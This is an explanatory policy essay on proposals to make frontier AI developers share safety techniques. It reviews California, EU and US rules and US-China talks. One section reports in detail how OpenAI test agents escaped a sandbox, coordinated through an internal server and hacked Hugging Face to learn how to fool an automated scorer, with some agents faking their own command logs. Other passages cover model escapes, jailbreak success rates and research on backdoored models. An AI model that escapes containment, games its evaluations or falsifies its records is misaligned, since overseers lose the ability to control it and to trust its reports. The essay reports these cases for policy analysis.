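# Should states require frontier AI developers to share safety techniques while withholding capabilities?

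## What would be shared, with whom, and what is required now

A proposed policy would have national governments require the companies that build the most capable AI models to share their methods for aligning, testing and safeguarding models, including with developers in other countries. Methods that make models more capable would stay secret. Supporters hope to spread safety techniques without spreading capabilities. Critics doubt that a law can separate the two, or that companies would keep developing safety techniques they had to give away.

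An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training, a process that uses huge amounts of data to adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the program's output is useful. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic or Google. Lawmakers set their thresholds by the amount of computation used in training, which is easier to check than capability. California's statute, which the legislation tracker GovBuddy publishes as *SB 53*, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including any used for later modifications. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the law firm Steptoe's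 *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. A company can therefore fall under the EU's strictest rules without counting as a frontier developer in California.

Capability means what a model can do, whether or not its developer wants it to. A model that can find a security flaw in an online shop's payment page can find it for the shop's owner or for a thief.

A safety technique is a method for making a model behave as intended, testing it for danger, or preventing its misuse. Alignment methods shape what a model tries to do. For example, a developer might train an assistant to tell a user that a tax deduction is not allowed, even when the user plainly hopes to hear that it is. Evaluation methods measure a model's dangerous abilities or tendencies. Testers might put a model in charge of a mock office inbox and see whether it deletes messages they told it to leave alone. Safeguards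 block or detect misuse of a model already in use. One example is a filter that reads conversations and stops any reply containing bomb-making instructions.

The categories overlap. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) groups filtering training data, training a model to refuse certain requests, and monitoring inputs and outputs together as "safety mitigations" for companies under EU law. Refusal training arguably belongs in two categories, since it shapes the model's conduct and also blocks misuse. Evaluation methods are listed separately and include question sets, adversarial testing ("red-teaming") and studies of how much a model helps a person with a dangerous task. A sharing law that used these terms would treat alignment methods and safeguards alike, although one may be much riskier to share than the other.

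### Reporting, access and transfer

A government might impose three duties on a developer that are easy to confuse. Suppose a company has built a filter that detects requests for help with a biological weapon. Under a reporting duty, the company tells an authority or the public that the filter exists and how often it fails. Under an access duty, it lets outside testers try to get past the filter, or examine the model with the filter switched off. Under a transfer requirement, it gives another developer the code, the training data, permission to use them and perhaps some of its engineers' time, so that the other developer can run the filter on its own model.

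The proposal concerns the duty of transfer. Reporting and access are ways to check on the company that built the filter. They may help a competitor a little by showing that something is possible, but a company can report truthfully and in detail on how well its filter works without revealing how to build one.

It also matters who receives the method. A developer's home government is probably the easiest case, and the US government already has its own channel for access. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked President Trump on September 9 to publish the voluntary framework behind an executive order of June 2. Under that framework, the federal government gets priority access to frontier models through a confidential process. Domestic competitors could use a safety technique at once, but they sell to the same customers as the company that would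 be giving it away. Developers in allied countries, such as France's Mistral for an American company, raise the added worry that they may not guard what they receive. The hard case is developers in rival countries, meaning mainly Chinese companies for Washington and American ones such as OpenAI for Beijing.

Foreign regulators are separate from these four recipients. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, receives a good deal of information from American companies but does not compete with them. Publication reaches every recipient at once, because a developer in Shenzhen can read a method on a company's website as easily as one in San Francisco can.

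### The rules as of late 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish on its internet website" a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to the text reproduced by GovBuddy. Catastrophic risk covers single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, through weapons assistance, unsupervised criminal conduct or a model's escape from control.

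The framework describes, among other things, how the company decides that a capability has become dangerous and how it responds. With each new frontier model, the company publishes summaries of its risk assessments. Every three months by default, it also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models. Any frontier developer, large or not, has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

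These are all reporting requirements. A company's framework has to cover its use of outside testers, but under the statute's wording, a company that used none could apparently comply by saying so. A company that promises outside testing is bound by that promise, because failing to follow its own framework is a violation. The duty to publish does not amount to a transfer of safety techniques either. Companies may remove whatever is "necessary to protect the frontier developer's trade secrets", and a description of a safeguard's purpose is much easier to publish than its design.

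EU law goes further by requiring access to technical documentation. The European Commission's *Article 53*, from the AI Act as it stood in July 2026, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation results ready for the authorities. The provider must also give documentation to firms that build products on the model, so that they have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring companies to transfer technical knowledge to one another. But the knowledge concerns the provider's own model, the recipients are customers, and the provider may protect its trade secrets. A bank that builds a chatbot on the model learns where the model is unreliable, but not how to align a model of its own.

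Developers of models with systemic risk have additional duties of notification, risk assessment and mitigation, and incident reporting, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, they must also give the AI Office access on request when it evaluates a model. The office can use independent experts and can request access through a programming interface or to the source code. Under a draft of the procedural rules, access could extend to the weights and the model's hosting infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026.

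Companies can show compliance with the Act by following the code of practice. They may choose another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but most of the relevant providers have signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues is far more detailed than the Californian statute. A signatory gives the AI Office its unredacted risk framework within five business days of adopting it, and a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. The report describes every safety mitigation and its limitations, and explains how the company ran each relevant evaluation, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. The deadline for a first report on a serious incident ranges from two days, if critical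 infrastructure fails, to 15 days, for serious harm to health or property.

The code commits signatories to let independent evaluators test the model's most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safety mitigations, and read the model's written-out reasoning where it exists. The code makes exceptions for models no riskier than ones already judged safe. Evaluators can publish their findings, and the company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

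The code encourages companies to share safety techniques, but its commitments do not require it. The encouragement comes in a recital, the part of the text that gives reasons, where signatories "recognise the advantages of collaborative efficiency", with the sharing of evaluation methods as an example. Signatories must, however, run evaluations that are at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research and technology, beyond accepted best practice. Each company therefore has to keep up with the forefront even though its competitors do not have to share their methods. Published research reveals some of these methods, but only those that companies choose to publish.

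The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is newer and much lighter. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence".) President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, together with leaders of six companies: Anthropic (Dario Amodei), OpenAI (Greg Brockman), Google (Sundar Pichai), xAI (Elon Musk), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang). The text, headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and quoted at length in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

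1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack into technical systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
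4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these and oversees the repairs.

The clause on hacking followed recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models under test had reached systems outside the test environment (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Of the three duties, the accord includes only access and reporting. The companies promise access to an auditor they partner with, and the reporting goes only to the company's own board. None of the accord's four layers gives a government agency the right to see anything. The companies also agreed to meet regularly on safety standards and best practices. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes this as an agreement to share best practices, but webindia123 says the companies will formulate them, which they could do without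 sharing any methods. The meetings may still become a channel for voluntary transfer among American competitors, though the accord's premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" suggests otherwise.

Nothing in the accord is enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories say "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei stressed to reporters that it was only "a start". Londono (2026), at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation, but found that it left other questions of frontier AI governance unanswered.

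None of California's SB 53, the EU AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models, the code's safety chapter or the White House accord requires developers to transfer safety methods to other developers, foreign or domestic. The statutes of other countries, including China, are not covered here. International declarations have not added such a requirement. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a text that mentioned a voluntary initiative to pool AI research capabilities but made no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

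Existing confidentiality rules would hinder a requirement to share safety techniques. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and EU law requires the AI Office to keep the documentation it receives confidential, including trade secrets. A regulator that learned of an unusually good safeguard at one company could not ordinarily pass the design to another. A government that wanted regulators to share such methods would have to write an exception to protections that helped make the reporting duties acceptable.

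### Where the positions part

Some people want governments to require developers to share safety techniques, including with foreign developers, because a badly aligned model can harm people far from the company that built it. Others would let each developer decide what to share and with whom. A third group would withhold safety techniques from developers in rival countries, arguing that the techniques would also help those developers compete.

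The camps disagree on five points. The most basic is whether safety methods can be separated from capabilities, since a technique for making a model follow instructions may also make it more useful. The second is what to learn from two partial precedents: forced technology transfer, where a government makes a firm hand over technology in exchange for market access or another benefit, and safety assistance between nuclear rivals. The third is whether developers would do less safety research if they had to give it away. The fourth is whether recipients would use the methods to make their models safer or take the added protection as a reason to build faster. The fifth is how to define a safety technique in a rule and check whether companies obeyed it.

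## The case for a requirement

The argument for making developers share safety techniques comes from the economics of public goods, and it has four steps:

1. An accident with one developer's model, or misuse of it, can harm people who have nothing to do with that developer, including people in other countries.
2. Any number of developers can use a safety technique at once without using it up.
3. A developer that weighs only its own gains and losses will share less than would be best for everyone.
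4. Governments should therefore require developers to share.

Suppose that helping a competitor install the filter for biological weapons requests would cost the company that built it $10 million and prevent $100 million of expected harm. If only $2 million of that harm would have fallen on the company itself, it would lose $8 million by sharing and will probably keep the filter to itself, although people as a whole would be $90 million better off if it shared. A self-interested company weighs the cost of sharing against its own benefit rather than everyone's, so the more of the harm falls on outsiders, the more often it will withhold techniques that society would gain from having shared.

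Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the public-good argument to support a proposal for compulsory release. They take it from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who argued in 1962 that private firms invest too little in inventions because others can copy them. Arrow's reasoning is slightly awkward for a transfer requirement, because a law that makes copying easier could lead developers to do less safety research by reducing the advantage they get from it.

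The case for a requirement depends mostly on the claim that developers left to themselves share too little. Supporters of purely voluntary sharing can accept that the harm from an accident spreads beyond the developer responsible, and that sharing a technique doesn't use it up. Developers also have selfish reasons to share, since a competitor's disaster could frighten customers and bring strict regulation on the whole industry. The case for compulsion assumes that these reasons are too weak to produce enough sharing.

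The argument also depends on an assumption missing from the four steps: some models are less safe because their developers lack methods that others have. A company that knows how to build a good filter but chooses not to would gain little from another developer's instructions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence that accidents affect outsiders comes from July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and datasets. (An agent is a model that takes actions on a computer, such as running programs, instead of only answering questions.) OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model could hack. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of the damage.

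The tests ran in a sandbox meant to keep agents off the open internet. According to a technical report by OpenAI, the agents could fetch software through an internal server, and they began using it to leave each other messages. On July 8 they exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Over the next few days they found Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally exposed, ran their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle the company's datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

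OpenAI missed several warnings. On June 27, an alert led staff to discover that agents were using the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI took the server offline on July 5 after finding that agents had gained administrator access, then resumed hacking tests two days later. It connected its agents to the break-in only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

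Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked.

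The agents had worked out within hours how to generate the correct answers. They held back because they expected the scorer to check how they had got them, but OpenAI had never set up such a check. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway. About 7% of the agents whose transcripts METR examined had also faked part of the record of their own commands, though only in small trials. METR relied on AI models to read most of the transcripts, and its remit did not cover how training had produced this behaviour.

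The breach at Hugging Face did modest harm. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no sign of tampering with its public models. The company had to rebuild the affected machines. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast comes from the head of a competing company, although he says that similar, less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic too.

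Such incidents also happen outside American companies. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, disclosed that agents in one of its tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". According to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), a US security firm reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had broken out of a British government test environment.

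The July attack supports the first step of the argument well, because Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test. It is much weaker evidence that developers lack methods. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe, but it had not applied them to these tests. A transfer requirement would have given OpenAI little it needed, unless a competitor had a better way to seal off a test. OpenAI also published detailed lessons for the industry, which is slight evidence against the claim that developers share too little, although few companies have such a public failure to explain.

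### Are some developers behind on safety?

Supporters of sharing often point to Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, using 19 sets of tests. With a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely, on average, than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

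CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the results to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". TechRepublic reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on its own machines rather than through DeepSeek's service. The test therefore left out any filters that the service adds. The figures are also out of date, because DeepSeek has since released newer models and other Chinese companies' models have overtaken the ones CAISI tested.

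Newer results are more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports tests, run in July 2026, of what was then probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). None of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2, and the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it withstood tailored hijacking attacks less well than closed American models did, and it never refused in ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

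This comparison was also not quite like for like, because CAISI tested the American models with the companies' filters on but ran GLM-5.2 from its downloaded weights, without any filters that Z.ai's own service might add. That is a fair test of what anyone can get from an open-weight model. Open weights also limit what sharing safety techniques could achieve, because people who run the model on their own computers can remove its safeguards, however good they are.

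The gap can reverse, depending on the test. In *ELBench* (2026), a set of tests for models used in education, Chinese models scored 95% to nearly 100% on refusing requests they should refuse, while American models scored 40% to 50%. Some requests concerned region-specific topics, which probably explains part of the difference. When the testers tried to trick the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 100% and Anthropic's Claude 90%, while several Chinese models scored between 40% and 70%.

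Chinese developers also differ. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a comparison of four Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5 gave unsafe answers 28% of the time, and models from Alibaba and MiniMax did so much less often. Differences can be large even between models released close together. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other.

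Models that answer more requests can sometimes help defenders. When Hugging Face's staff analysed the July attack, they first sent the attackers' commands to commercial frontier models. The models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, so the staff used GLM-5.2 instead.

On balance, American models seem harder to trick, and they give away less about biology. It is less clear whether Chinese developers lack the methods to catch up. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro blocked every harmful request made directly, but three simple attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. The study did not test an American model for comparison. One of the attacks was a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, which still worked unchanged. DeepSeek could have read that post, so the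 failure seems to reflect a lack of effort at least as much as a lack of knowledge. Outsiders have little other evidence. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 models from nine Chinese companies, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), though the companies may have tested others privately.

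The gap matters more as the models improve. CAISI estimates that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly eight months in capability. In a joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got through 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. (The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the result says nothing about whose were better.)

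Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the US economy, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), so Americans would be among those harmed if these models failed. A supporter of sharing would see this as a reason to help Chinese developers fix their models, but the committee's first recommendation is to build an American alternative.

### Releasing small versions of large models

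Upadhyay and colleagues, who all work at the company Martian, propose requiring any company that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog model" of it within one to three months, rather than share its safety techniques. The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% as many weights, so a model with a trillion weights would need an analog with 5 to 50 billion.

The company would train the analog on the same data as the large model, then train it to imitate the large model's output, a process called distillation. It would publish the weights, the training scripts and a general description of the data under a licence that lets almost anyone use them. Regulators could fine a company that refused, or suspend its future releases. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate the direct cost at about $93,000 for an analog with 8 billion weights, or roughly 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model.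 A larger analog would cost more, and 8 billion is near the bottom of the permitted range for a trillion-weight model.

Independent researchers would look for faults and fixes in the analog, and the developer would apply what they learned to the large model. The proposal therefore applies the public-good argument at an earlier stage, since the law would require companies to share something to study and outsiders would do much of the safety research. Developers would not have to give competitors the filters they had paid to build.

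All of this depends on findings from a small model holding true for a large one. The main evidence concerns steering vectors, which are sets of amounts added to the numbers that make up a model's internal state as it processes text. Adding the right amounts can push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction, such as refusing more often. Narmeen Oozeer, one of the proposal's four authors, and colleagues worked with models that had a planted backdoor, which made them misbehave whenever a certain trigger appeared. They found a vector that almost eliminated the misbehaviour in a model with half a billion weights. When they translated it for models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, misbehaviour fell from nearly 100% to under 5% in both. In a separate study, Andrew Lee and colleagues moved vectors from models with 1 and 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion, and the effects matched those of vectors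 made for the larger model.

These results are encouraging, but they cover only small differences in model size. The biggest jump was eightfold, from 1 billion weights to 8 billion, whereas the mandate would rely on jumps of 20 to 200 times. Upadhyay and colleagues accept that some behaviour may appear only in frontier-sized models and that research on transfer is at an early stage. The Hugging Face attack illustrates the problem, because it required agents that could work for days, divide up tasks and discover unknown software flaws. A model a twentieth of the size would probably have got stuck much earlier, and researchers studying it would have seen little to fix.

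The analog also gives away capability, because distillation copies what the large model can do. Upadhyay and colleagues say analogs would be too weak to compete with the originals, but they also cite research in which compressing a model reduced its capability by less than 2%. These claims seem hard to reconcile. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and it wants to penalise illicit extraction. The mandate would require American companies to carry out a limited extraction themselves and publish the result online.

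Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that an analog might reveal a company's training data, architecture or methods, and that people could use it to develop jailbreaks. They propose security checks before release, delays and limits on size. But if safety fixes carry over from the small model to the large one, attacks may well carry over too. They also count faster AI progress among the mandate's benefits, so the mandate fits poorly with a policy of withholding capabilities.

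### Who wants compulsion

Calls for compulsion are much rarer than calls for cooperation, and people who want compulsion usually want something other than the sharing of safety techniques. Upadhyay and colleagues want developers to release small models. Amodei wants governments to make frontier companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.

Others want more openness but do not ask for a law. After the July attack, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Delangue's company makes its money from open sharing. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, proposes that Washington and Beijing discuss how to run safety tests and build filters, but not anything that requires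 access to a model's inner workings. This limit is close to the proposed requirement's line between safety and capability, but the two governments would set it by agreement.

Governments that ask for wider access to AI have aims beyond the sharing of safety techniques. In July 2026 China's president, Xi Jinping, called for AI to be "a symphony of international cooperation" and promised to work with countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, asked for "responsible openness" of models and "fair access to compute and data" in a foreword to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In these statements, neither man called for forcing companies to share safety techniques.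 Computing power and data would help a country build more capable models, so a law that required companies to share only safety techniques would leave much of Vaishnaw's request unmet.

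## The cases for voluntary sharing and for withholding

Anthropic was founded partly on a theory that safety practices can spread without compulsion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive calls this a "race to the top". In this theory, a careful company publishes its safety techniques, and competitors can adopt them. Its practices attract talented people, which pushes competitors to match those practices. It also publishes detailed risk analyses, which help the public oversee the whole industry.

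When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

This kind of pressure changes what a company wants to do. Suppose three engineers turn down jobs at a company because Anthropic lets outsiders test its models more thoroughly. The company now has a reason to improve its testing, although nobody has told it how. A transfer requirement would show the company how to improve but wouldn't give it a reason to. The old jailbreak that still worked on DeepSeek's model suggests that lack of motive may well be a bigger problem than lack of knowledge.

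The evidence for the race to the top is limited, though. Amodei describes his own company's influence, and he calls the practice only "X", without saying which competitors changed what. The pressure is probably also weaker across borders. Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese companies, so Moonshot has little risk of losing customers in Shanghai to it.

Amodei also concedes that a company has more influence when it leads, but that leading speeds up the whole field. He does not rely on voluntary action alone, and proposes legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and the pace of frontier development. None of these five principles, as he outlines them, would require a company to give its methods to a competitor.

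### What competitors can afford to share

In May 2026, safety researchers met in Singapore to agree on research priorities. The resulting 2026 Singapore Consensus has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. It is not binding, but it offers a rough test for what rivals can share: research on managing AI's risks is often in everyone's interest, at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property, because sharing it gives away little or no competitive advantage.

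Developers can share some safety techniques and lose almost no competitive advantage. A filter that removes images of child abuse from training data is one example, because no company wins customers when its competitors' data contain such images. The consensus describes the science in this area as comparatively mature and the remaining problem as getting everyone to adopt common standards. Its priorities also include shared filters for weapons-related training data and shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI.

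Other techniques fail the test. For example, a training method that stops an agent from deleting the wrong files would be worth a great deal to a company that sells agents to businesses. The consensus is that worries about reliability and security are among the main obstacles to the adoption of agents, so whoever solves these problems first will have a commercial advantage.

The techniques that pass the test are therefore mostly ones that developers have little reason to hide. Voluntary sharing can still help with these, because companies often neglect cheap work that earns them nothing. A transfer requirement would matter most for the valuable techniques, which developers would also fight hardest to keep.

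The consensus gives some support to Amodei's emphasis on motives. It says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them. But it also calls for stronger accountability, which seems closer to regulation than to reputational pressure.

### Three summits in 2026

Governments can also spread safety techniques by negotiating. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at each of their three meetings in 2026. The May meeting, in China, seemed likely to end a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*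 (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping models away from non-state actors.

In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the governments formally established the dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Stan notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

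The two governments' statements differed even on the name of the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese wording, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, said the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

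At the third meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

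None of the announced terms commits either government to share safety techniques. The incident channel comes closest, but it is for reporting incidents. A warning that an agent had escaped from a test in Beijing would be of immediate help to American network operators, but it would not help the Chinese developer build a better test environment.

Some people want the talks to go further. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that the two governments find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America suggested a smaller step, telling ThePrint that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important start.

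Distrust makes even the smaller aim difficult. Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier talks turned into "energetic airings of grievances". In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's rise. The US government gave such suspicions some support when it tightened its limits on chip sales to China three days before the Shenzhen meeting. A Chinese developer that doubts American motives may not want to run an American filter inside its products, even a free one.

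### What developers publish and what they keep

An obvious weakness of voluntary sharing is that companies are likely to stop wherever it becomes expensive. The public record roughly fits this prediction, but it is hard to interpret because published work is easy to count, while a technique that a company keeps secret may leave no trace.

Anthropic has published the constitution it uses in training, which describes how its Claude models should behave and why. A competitor could easily copy the text but would still need training methods that make a model follow it. Amodei also cites the company's August 2026 risk report as an example of informing the public, though the public version is redacted. Some redactions may protect security rather than profits, since a detailed account of a model's weaknesses would help attackers.

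American companies publish more about their safety testing than Chinese ones. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a US Senate subcommittee that most major American developers publish details of their tests for misaligned behaviour and that leading Chinese developers generally do not. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

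These comparisons concern test results much more than methods, but they suggest why a company might publish without being legally required to. Chhabra proposed that the United States and its allies promote voluntary standards for trusted AI. They could begin by urging developers to test models before release and publish the results. He expected this to make allied countries prefer "transparent American AI models". Publishing is good marketing for a company whose results look better than its competitors', but much less attractive to the company with the worst results, whose models outsiders most need to know about.

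Companies also share techniques when they face the same threat. Anthropic wants the government to make it easier for American developers to exchange technical information about foreign companies that copy their models. All of them would gain from that exchange without helping a Chinese competitor. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult, so even willing companies may need the government's help. A law that allowed developers to cooperate on safety would be a much smaller step than one that required it.

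### How a lead could buy time

The case for withholding knowledge from rivals starts with the value of being ahead. Anthropic argues that if Chinese models match American ones or are close behind, companies on both sides will feel pressure to release new models without prudent testing, and governments may hesitate to regulate for fear of losing the race. It thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act now, which would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules.

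The size of the lead matters because developers lose some of it when they slow down for safety. CAISI estimates that American developers are roughly eight months ahead of Chinese developers. If the Americans stopped for a year to work on alignment and the Chinese continued at the same speed, the Chinese would end up about four months ahead. With a 24-month lead, the Americans could take the same year and still be a year ahead. Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent advancing alignment could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

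Anthropic mainly wants the government to stop chip smuggling, end Chinese developers' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Chhabra also asked Congress and the administration to consider restricting Chinese companies' access to frontier models. Anthropic already refuses to serve companies in any country that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. One reason Chhabra gives is that Chinese law can compel companies to cooperate with the army and the intelligence services. Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competition, although Chhabra says the company's own restrictions put national security ahead of its near-term profits.

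Neither the paper nor the testimony calls for keeping safety techniques from China. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and expects them to go best when the United States has a large lead. Bessent made a similar connection in May, when he said that the Chinese were "substantially behind us" just before announcing that the two countries would start talking, as quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. According to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, some experts think safety talks require keeping or tightening chip controls, while others think they require loosening them.

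The argument extends to safety techniques only with the added premise that a safer model is also more useful. A bank will not let an agent handle payments if an instruction hidden in an email can take control of it. A defence against such attacks makes the agent safer and the bank willing to buy it. Anthropic warns that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster, and a defence that removed customers' doubts about those models might help it do so.

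The same reasoning applies to weapons. Anthropic says the Chinese army is already buying commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. A commander would value an alignment method that makes a model follow instructions reliably. Safeguards raise a separate worry, which neither Anthropic document discusses. A government whose hackers want to misuse American models would learn something about how to get past a filter by studying its design.

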